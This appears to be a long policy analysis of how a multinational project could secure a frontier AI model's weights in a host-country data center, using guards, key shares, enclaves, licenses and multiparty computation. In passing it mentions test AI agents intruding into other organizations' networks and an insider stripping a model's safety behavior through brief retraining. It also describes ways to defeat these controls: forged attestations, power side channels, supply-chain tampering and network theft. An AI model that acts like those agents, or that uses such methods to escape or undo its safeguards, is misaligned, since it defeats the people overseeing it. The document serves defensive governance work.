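The dispute over Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England was about whose instructions the Bank should follow. Nobody claimed that any gold was missing or that the vault was unsafe. About 31 tonnes lay in London when Nicolás Maduro's government tried to withdraw it. Britain had recognized his opponent, Juan Guaidó, as interim president in 2019, and each man appointed his own board for the central bank. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts must follow the British government's choice of president,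 so the host's foreign ministry in effect decided whose instructions counted. Further rulings up to 2023 went against Maduro's board.

After a coup or a contested election, a joint project could easily face two governments claiming the same vote, while one of them has the hardware module with the key share. The agreement should specify who decides between them. The safest rule is probably to suspend that vote until the other members agree on which government to recognize, though with a threshold of four, the remaining four members would have to be unanimous in the meantime.

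Some gold owners have responded by moving it. The Dutch central bank shifted 86 tonnes from the United States and Canada to London in 2026, citing "increasing geopolitical unrest", according to Gulf News' *Dutch shift 86 tonnes of gold from US, Canada to UK*. It now keeps its gold in four countries, with no more than a third in any of them. France sold its last 129 tonnes in New York and bought replacement bars for its vault in Paris, but its central bank's governor denied any political motive, according to RFI's *French central bank nets €13bn by pulling gold out of US reserves* (2026). Germany has left its gold in New York for now.

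A central bank can protect its gold by withdrawing it, because the custodian then no longer has the bars. A member of the agreement would need to act on its doubts about the host much earlier than a central bank does, because withdrawing the weights would not remove any copies the host may already have made.

### What a host agreement adds

A host agreement is a treaty that sets out who owns the property on a site and what the host may do there. If the site is inviolable, the host's police, courts and tax officials may not enter without permission. The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan operates under a host agreement signed in 2015. The agency stores about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country, as a reserve for states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who gets it, while Kazakhstan guards it. The agency's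 general agreement on privileges and immunities protects its property from search, requisition and expropriation.

For a data center, such terms would settle much of what the gold cases left open. The weights would belong to a joint body rather than to any government, and the guards would take orders from that body. A local court could not seize the racks to pay a creditor, and a witness who erased the weights under the agreed conditions could not be imprisoned for sabotage. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. The data center's members would also want guaranteed visas and flights for their guards, since a host could leave the posts unstaffed by blocking every replacement, without expelling anyone.

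The uranium bank has never been seriously tested, however. Kazakhstan has almost nothing to gain by taking the stored material, because it already mines more uranium than any other country and the material would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. A state hosting a frontier model would have much more to gain by taking the weights.

Inviolability can fail in minutes when the host wants something badly. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off relations, and most governments in the region condemned the raid, but Ecuador kept him in custody. The law made the breach unmistakable and its diplomatic consequences worse. Inviolability may do the same for a data center, and it gives the other members an agreed point at which to erase the racks, when the first unauthorized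 officer enters.

### Choosing a site and a penalty

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore for their consortium. A small neutral state has fewer military uses for the model than a great power and would suffer more from penalties, so the other members could deter it more easily. But it is also less able to resist pressure or force from a large state that wants the model, and other countries' wars could still reach it. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone strike in May 2026 had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had needed backup diesel generators. Neutrality seems most useful against covert violations by the host and least useful against an invasion by another state.

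Keeping key shares abroad is the cheapest remedy, and there is little reason to do without it. With four shares out of the host's reach, the other members don't need to win a fight or a lawsuit to keep the encrypted drives locked. But the shares protect the weights in a seizure only if the racks have already erased their decrypted copies.

**Dependence on foreign parts or power.** Forethought suggests that the countries behind the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold GPUs and lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, to bring the United States into a joint project. They could use the same threat to keep a host in line. It requires no violence, and it hurts more each year as rivals buy better chips. But it works slowly. At the Llama 3 failure rate of about 9 percent a year, a host without spare parts would still have

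72,000 × 0.91⁵ ≈ 45,000

working accelerators after five years, and 25 are enough to hold the model.

Cutting off foreign electricity can stop a host from running the model on a large scale, but it cannot stop the theft. The supply can stop within seconds, and few hosts could replace overnight the roughly 86 megawatts that the building's accelerators need. But a single rack's accelerators need only 86 kilowatts, which a generator on a truck can supply. If the enclosures lack stored energy, cutting the power might even interrupt the erasure.

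**Reciprocal sites.** Two rival members could each host a data center staffed partly by the other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union monitored the gates of each other's missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna. A host that expelled the foreign guards would have its own guards expelled the same day. The other members would also keep a working site, so seizing one site would not end the project.

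The argument against a second site is that both sites would hold the whole model, which doubles the places where someone could steal it. Retaliation doesn't repair the damage. If one rival seizes the weights and the other responds in kind, each has a private copy and the remaining members control neither.

Reciprocity would work better if the sites did different jobs, for example if one state hosted the current model and its rival hosted the training of the next. A host that seized the current model would lose its share of the successor, and a stolen model soon falls behind. This could strongly deter seizure while the host needs the other parties to build the successor. The deterrent would weaken once a model could do most of that work itself. Forethought proposed its kill switches because it feared a takeover at about that point.

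## Does physical custody carry most of the enforcement burden?

Once soldiers hold the building, the guards have lost, and the weights are safe only if the racks have erased their copies and the key shares are abroad. Custody clearly cannot enforce the agreement alone. The stronger claim in its favor is that it does most of the enforcing and cryptography only assists. That claim could mean any of these:

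- The agreement fails without custody.
- Custody removes the largest share of the risk.
- Custody takes most of the money and staff that the members spend on enforcement.

An enforcement measure can be necessary even if it costs very little. Splitting the key into shares, for example, is almost free, but without it the host could hold the whole key and start the model alone.

Cost is the easiest to estimate. In the worked example, 60 guards and witnesses at $500,000 each cost $30 million a year. If the members shred failed accelerators that the manufacturer would have replaced for free, they lose up to

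72,000 accelerators × 0.09 × $40,000 ≈ $260 million a year

Custody then costs about $290 million a year, of which wages are only a tenth. Enclaves come with the processors, and ten hardware modules for the key shares, at an assumed $50,000 each, would be a one-time cost of $500,000. Custody therefore accounts for nearly all enforcement spending, but only because of how the members chose to run the model. With multiparty computation, each of the five sites would do at least as much arithmetic as one unprotected site. The members would have to buy at least four more sets of accelerators, for about $11.5 billion, and most enforcement spending would go to cryptography.

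*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. These limits apply to inspectors who travel between many sites, but much less to a single building with resident staff.

Each safeguard's share of the risk reduction is harder to estimate because it depends on which safeguard is counted first. Suppose custody stops 90 percent of the host's covert attempts to probe the hardware, and an enclave stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it. Out of 100 attempts, the safeguard counted first is credited with stopping 90, and the other with stopping nine. The order matters less if one safeguard is weak. If the enclave stops only 10 percent, custody is credited with stopping 90 attempts when counted first and 81 when counted second, which is most of the attempts stopped in either case.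 Published attacks on enclaves make the 10 percent figure more realistic against a covert host.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for custody runs as follows:

1. While the model runs, its weights exist in plaintext somewhere.
2. Unsupervised access to that hardware is enough to extract the weights, or to forge an attestation and receive the keys.
3. No available technique removes this exposure at an acceptable cost.
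4. Custody can close it.

If these premises are true, the agreement fails without custody. It doesn't follow that custody removes the most risk, because they leave out thefts in which nobody touches the hardware.

### Plaintext weights

A model can run under multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption without ever appearing in readable form, so the premise that a running model must exist in plaintext holds only for models that run at ordinary speed. It therefore depends on the later premise about how much these methods slow a model down.

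The members could also make the plaintext less exposed without any new cryptography. Instead of keeping a full copy in every rack, they could load one twenty-fifth of the model into each, with its own key, and pass the work from rack to rack. A thief would then have to read 25 racks instead of one. If inspectors check 100 of the 1,000 racks at random, their chance of checking at least one of those 25 is about

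1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

compared with 10 percent for a single rack. Even if each check catches only half of all tampering, the chance of detection rises from 5 percent to about 72 percent. Each slice would be in 40 racks, so one failed rack would not stop the model. The price is more traffic between racks, which the members would have to encrypt.

This protects much better against a covert thief. It does not refute the premise that physical custody carries most of the enforcement burden, because the plaintext weights are still in the building, and soldiers who control every rack can collect all the slices.

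### Unsupervised access

The interposer attacks are good evidence for the premise about access when the threat is forged attestations. They are weaker evidence when the threat is direct extraction of a model, because the researchers took keys from processors, not models from accelerators. A defender of enclaves could fairly object that a key is much smaller than a model and much easier to steal.

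A host that steals a processor's attestation key can use it to forge an attestation and receive the members' key shares. Accepting only listed processors does not refute the premise that physical custody carries most of the enforcement burden, because a host with unsupervised access to the joint building could take the key from a listed processor.

The evidence on direct extraction is mostly expert judgment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered existing AI chips probably insecure against the most capable states, partly because nobody seemed to have tested them rigorously enough. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, from March 2026, still says that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and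 Gershovich, says that today's AI hardware is probably also poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures a machine's power use or radio emissions to infer its secrets. Independent researchers have trouble checking this because the designs are not public.

These judgments agree, but a successful extraction from a large accelerator would be much better evidence. The premise is almost certainly true if the host wants to forge an attestation, but only plausible if it wants to read the weights directly.

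### What counts as an acceptable cost

Members who rarely use the model might accept delays that would ruin a commercial service. At the earlier estimate of 100 seconds per token under multiparty computation, a 1,000-token answer takes about 28 hours. Five governments that want a dozen answers a month could accept that wait. Since many answers can be computed at once, they could ask all twelve questions on the same day.

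But a frontier model is valuable mainly because people can use it heavily. If a member waits a day for each answer while rivals outside the agreement get theirs in seconds, it has a strong reason to leave. The premise about cost therefore holds for most purposes for which states would want a joint model.

Less demanding ways of splitting the model exist, but only in outline. Scher and Thiergart describe a speculative scheme for finding out where a model is in use, in which one small part of the model, such as a single layer, runs in a monitored data center while the rest runs elsewhere. Members of a joint project could put one layer in another country, so that the host never has a complete copy. If a round trip between the two sites takes a tenth of a second, each user gets at most ten tokens a second, which is slow but usable.

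There are two problems with this. The host sees everything that goes into the missing layer and everything that comes out, which is exactly the data it would need to train a substitute. Scher and Thiergart recognize that the separate part has to be very hard to reproduce. The scheme also conflicts with the slow outgoing line. Suppose that the layers pass on 10,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token. A line of one megabit per second carries 125,000 bytes per second, which allows

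125,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 6 tokens per second

for the entire building, against roughly 31,000 if only text goes out. The members would have to choose between withholding a layer and keeping the line slow, and the slow line looks like the better protection.

The premise about cost could also become false. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. New chips with better security would take at least two years. The case for custody is therefore strongest for a project that starts now. A treaty meant to last decades should let members reduce the guard force if independent tests show that better hardware works.

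### How much custody can close

The last premise is the weakest. The Los Alamos and Argonne teams defeated every seal design in their published tests, guards can be bribed, and the building stands on the host's land. Custody also begins too late to deal with tampering at the factory. IAPS lists supply-chain attacks, which can involve cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips, among the most neglected threats. It considers parts made in China especially risky. A joint project that includes China would also have to address Chinese suspicions about American parts.

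Physical barriers also don't stop some leaks. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that an attacker who samples an accelerator's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data even when its protected mode is on. Because the host supplies the electricity, the members should distribute it inside the building themselves and let the host meter only the total, which Harack and colleagues consider too coarse for such theft.

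A defender of custody can concede all this and still reasonably argue that the host needs time, tools and privacy more than a single moment of access. Guards who sometimes make mistakes still deny the host these on most days, and the host can't know in advance when the guards will fail. If custody cuts unsupervised access from months to a few minutes a year, and the racks erase their contents during those minutes, most of the practical exposure is gone.

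The premise should therefore be that custody can make unsupervised access rare and usually visible. This weaker premise is enough to show that custody is necessary in the worked example, because if the model runs at normal speed in one building and nobody watches the host, nothing else in current use would reliably stop the host from copying it.

### Theft over the network

Guards can't stop a thief who steals weights over a network. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack them and estimates which attackers could carry out each. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* names eight of the report's nine categories. An attacker could often carry out four of these from another country: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access controls and bypassing the security system. Unauthorized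 physical access is only one category, although guards and witnesses can also help against supply-chain tampering and bribery.

The number of categories does not measure how often thieves use each one, and the list was not meant for a building whose owner is a suspect. But later assessments give no reason to dismiss network attacks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about RAND's third security level, which is not meant to stop states. IAPS says that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important American networks undetected for months or even years. In 2026, AI agents under test at American companies got into other organizations' systems over networks, including Hugging Face's in July. The agents' known aim was not to steal weights, but a jointly owned model with similar skills could attack from inside the building, and guards in the rack hall would see nothing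 unusual.

Custody can still help, because stolen data has to leave through a cable. IAPS distinguishes three routes out, which are the main network, the management network that operators use to control machines remotely, and covert channels. The members' staff can inspect the walls for extra cables and guard the device that limits how fast data moves through the permitted ones. IAPS calls weights unusually defensible because terabytes are hard to move secretly and impossible to memorize.

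The slow line offers less protection against an intruder who can stay hidden for a year, because at one megabit per second they could copy all the weights in that time. Network monitors and software would have to detect such a slow leak.

Whether custody removes most of the risk depends largely on how much of the risk comes over the network. Let *h* be the share that comes through people and hardware on site, and suppose that custody removes 80 percent of it. If custody does nothing against network theft, it removes more than half of the total only when

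0.8*h* > 0.5, or *h* > 62.5 percent

If the guarded slow line also prevents half of all network theft, custody removes

0.8*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) = 0.5 + 0.3*h*

which is at least half for any value of *h*. So the answer can turn on whether the speed limit counts as custody or as network security. It needs both, since guards can't set the limit and software can't stop someone from plugging in another cable.

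Nobody appears to have measured *h*. It is probably low for an AI company that owns its building and trusts its government, and much higher for a joint site, where the most capable potential attacker already owns the land. Physical custody plausibly removes the largest share of the risk from a host acting covertly, but the evidence doesn't support that claim for all attackers combined.

Physical custody of the weights also does not protect the knowledge used to create them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods that improve AI systems. If the host's engineers learn how to train the joint model, the host may be able to build its own without unsealing the racks.

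### What a guard cannot see

A rack used for an approved medical study looks the same from the aisle as one used to plan a cyberattack. Guards can keep a rack closed without knowing what it is computing. This is a serious gap because the members agreed to control how the model runs as well as who holds it.

People can check simpler things, such as whether chips are powered off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips to be powered off whenever inspectors could not otherwise rule out forbidden uses. Inspectors or approved devices would then verify continuously that the chips stayed off. Physical custody is most reliable in this case, but nobody can use the model while the chips are off.

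Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to limit the kind of computation that accelerators perform without having to read it. The members could connect the accelerators in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text out, but they would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. This approach requires physical access and monitoring, but no access to code.

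The joint model fits in one such group, so the members could still run it, but they could not retrain it using all the building's accelerators without changing cables in front of witnesses. Smaller changes might need only one group. An insider could probably weaken the model's safety behavior with a short round of extra training on no more than 128 accelerators. The limit also does not distinguish approved questions from forbidden ones.

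To prevent or detect a forbidden run, the members need enclaves that accept only approved software, or records they can check later, such as those from the traffic monitors that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Guards have to protect the enclaves and the records, but they do not detect forbidden runs themselves.

### Keys in other capitals

The host can expel the guards in an afternoon, but its police have no power over the key shares held in the other capitals, so in this respect keys constrain the host much better than guards do. Similarly, the coded locks on American nuclear bombs in Europe were harder to overcome than a sentry.

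The members could extend that control to the running hardware with licenses, which are short-lived permissions that a chip or rack needs to keep working. Harack and colleagues compare several places to put the system that issues them. If the monitored state controls the system, it can leave the agreement with all its hardware working. If the other side controls it, the monitored state can lose the use of its hardware by leaving, but may see the arrangement as a weakness. Several parties can also share the power to issue licenses, each holding a key. Requiring all of them to agree would give every keyholder a veto, and destroying a single key would stop all future licenses. Under the four-of-five rule in the worked example, the keyholders can still issue licenses after one key is lost.

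If licenses last a week, expelled members could stop the licensed racks within seven days by refusing to renew the licenses. How well this works would depend largely on where the lock is. Harack and colleagues think that simple locks on racks might be easy to bypass, while locks built into chips could be extremely hard to bypass. However, adding new functions to chips takes years, and rival states may be unable to verify that the chips have no hidden functions.

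The counterargument in favor of custody is that neither a share nor a license protects weights once the host has copied them from a running rack onto other chips. If the model runs all year, somebody has to guard the racks nearly all the time.

### Three studies of verification

Three long studies deal with closely related questions, though each is about verifying rules on AI rather than holding jointly owned weights. They are not fully independent, because Scher also contributed to the study by Harack and colleagues, and Brundage contributed to both that study and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

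Scher and Thiergart give custody the most support. They say that greater access, such as inspections of data centers, "can often substitute" for technology that isn't ready. Their clearest example is counting chips, which inspectors could start almost immediately with cameras and a registry. They are more cautious about weights, and do not claim that guards with today's tools could already secure them. They estimate that making a data center secure enough to keep a model's weights inside would take one to five years, and they require the security to withstand insiders from the country that operates the data center.

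Baker and colleagues seem at first to contradict them. They propose six "largely independent" layers, and guards are not among them. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one should be able to verify compliance alone.

But several of the technical layers assume physical protection. The network and sensor layers call for small computing clusters that both sides can secure physically, and the researchers list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems. This weakens the independence of the layers. Suppose that the three technical layers each miss 20 percent of violations. If they fail independently, all three miss the same violation

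0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent

of the time. Now suppose that physical protection fails in 5 percent of cases and disables all three layers together:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8 percent

The shared weakness makes a missed violation about seven times more likely. Whistleblowers and intelligence services are worth keeping because they don't depend on the enclosures.

The six layers also have a different target. Baker and colleagues want to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, but a stolen copy of the joint model can run on 25 chips. Their system might work as intended and still miss a host running a private copy in one rack. Joint control has to prevent copying, so custody matters more here than in their study.

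Harack and colleagues describe the data center closest to the worked example. Both sides inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless they both agree. Harack and colleagues also assume continuous monitoring of the hardware, because someone with physical access might defeat the chips' protections. But they consider checks that rely on personnel too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They think people should protect and supplement the technical system, not replace it.

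They intend the building mainly for verification, which makes some of their choices safer than they would be for a joint model. For example, either side might reserve the right to wipe every memory device without the other's consent. If the building holds temporary copies for testing, the owners still have the originals after a wipe. But if it runs a model that five countries rely on, one nervous government could stop all their work. They also argue that hosting a verification center gives a neutral state little power, but a state hosting the only running copy of a frontier model would gain a great deal.

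Harack and colleagues think construction of such centers could begin immediately, yet they acknowledge security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Both can be true if the first buildings are pilots that hold nothing irreplaceable. Harack and colleagues also rate agreements to pool resources as highly verifiable today, because joint institutions normally show their members enough to rule out misuse. This reassures members about budgets and approved work, but a secret copy is much harder to rule out because the host would have to prove that none exists.

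### Six ways to break the agreement

In the table below, a layer is "necessary" against an attack if the members in the worked example have no good substitute for it. Custody includes the enclosures that erase their contents. The last column rates an alternative in which the members split the model between five countries and run it by multiparty computation, so it never has the label "necessary".

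| Attack | Custody | Enclaves | Key shares | Multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network theft | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| One insider | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Covert probing by the host | Necessary | Helpful | Useless during a run | Helpful |
| A swapped part | Necessary | Helpful | Useless during a run | Helpful |
| Unapproved run by authorized staff | Helpful | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful |
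| Open seizure | Necessary | Useless | Necessary | Helpful |

Ordinary network security, which the table doesn't include, provides most of the protection against theft over the network. Physical custody keeps the permitted network connection slow and prevents anyone from adding another. An enclave can keep the weights from an intruder who has taken over the operating system, unless the enclave has a software flaw. Splitting the decryption key into shares makes a stolen encrypted file useless. With multiparty computation, the intruder would have to break into four sites.

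A technician acting alone can reach the hardware with his badge, so someone else has to watch. The enclave forces him to use a physical attack, which takes time and equipment that a witness may notice. He cannot unlock the stored file because he has at most one state's share of the key. If the model were split between countries, he could steal only the piece at his own site.

**A host that covertly probes the hardware** has skilled staff, a laboratory and years to practice, so an enclave mainly makes the attack slower and more specialized. The key shares no longer help once the model is running. Physical custody helps because the host never gets time alone with the racks. Multiparty computation is the only real alternative in the table, because it leaves the host with one piece that is useless on its own, but it would make the model far too slow for most uses.

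Attestation can reveal that someone has swapped in an unlisted processor. It may miss an interposer next to a genuine processor, but witnesses can find one by comparing the server tray with its reference photographs. Neither method would detect a chip that its maker altered invisibly during manufacture. Selecting parts at random from the store makes it harder to get such a chip into a particular rack. Splitting the model between sites helps only if the sites buy from different suppliers, since the same altered chip in four countries would defeat the split.

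A guard has no reason to keep out authorized staff and can't tell whether the model run they start is approved. If the weights aren't already loaded on the racks, four members have to release their shares before anyone can start the model. Once it is running, an enclave has to block unapproved software and record users' queries. Physical custody protects the enclave and its records from tampering. In multiparty computation, at least four sites take part in every answer, so their operators could refuse an unapproved run if they can tell what they are being asked to compute.

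If the host country openly seizes the data center, the guards can only delay its soldiers, but the enclosures can erase the weights before anyone reads them. Erasure and key shares held abroad are both necessary, because the host could take the plaintext if it weren't erased, and could unlock the encrypted drives if no key shares were abroad. Enclaves add almost nothing once the host has unlimited time alone with the machines. If the members had split the model, the soldiers would find one piece and would need three more from other countries.
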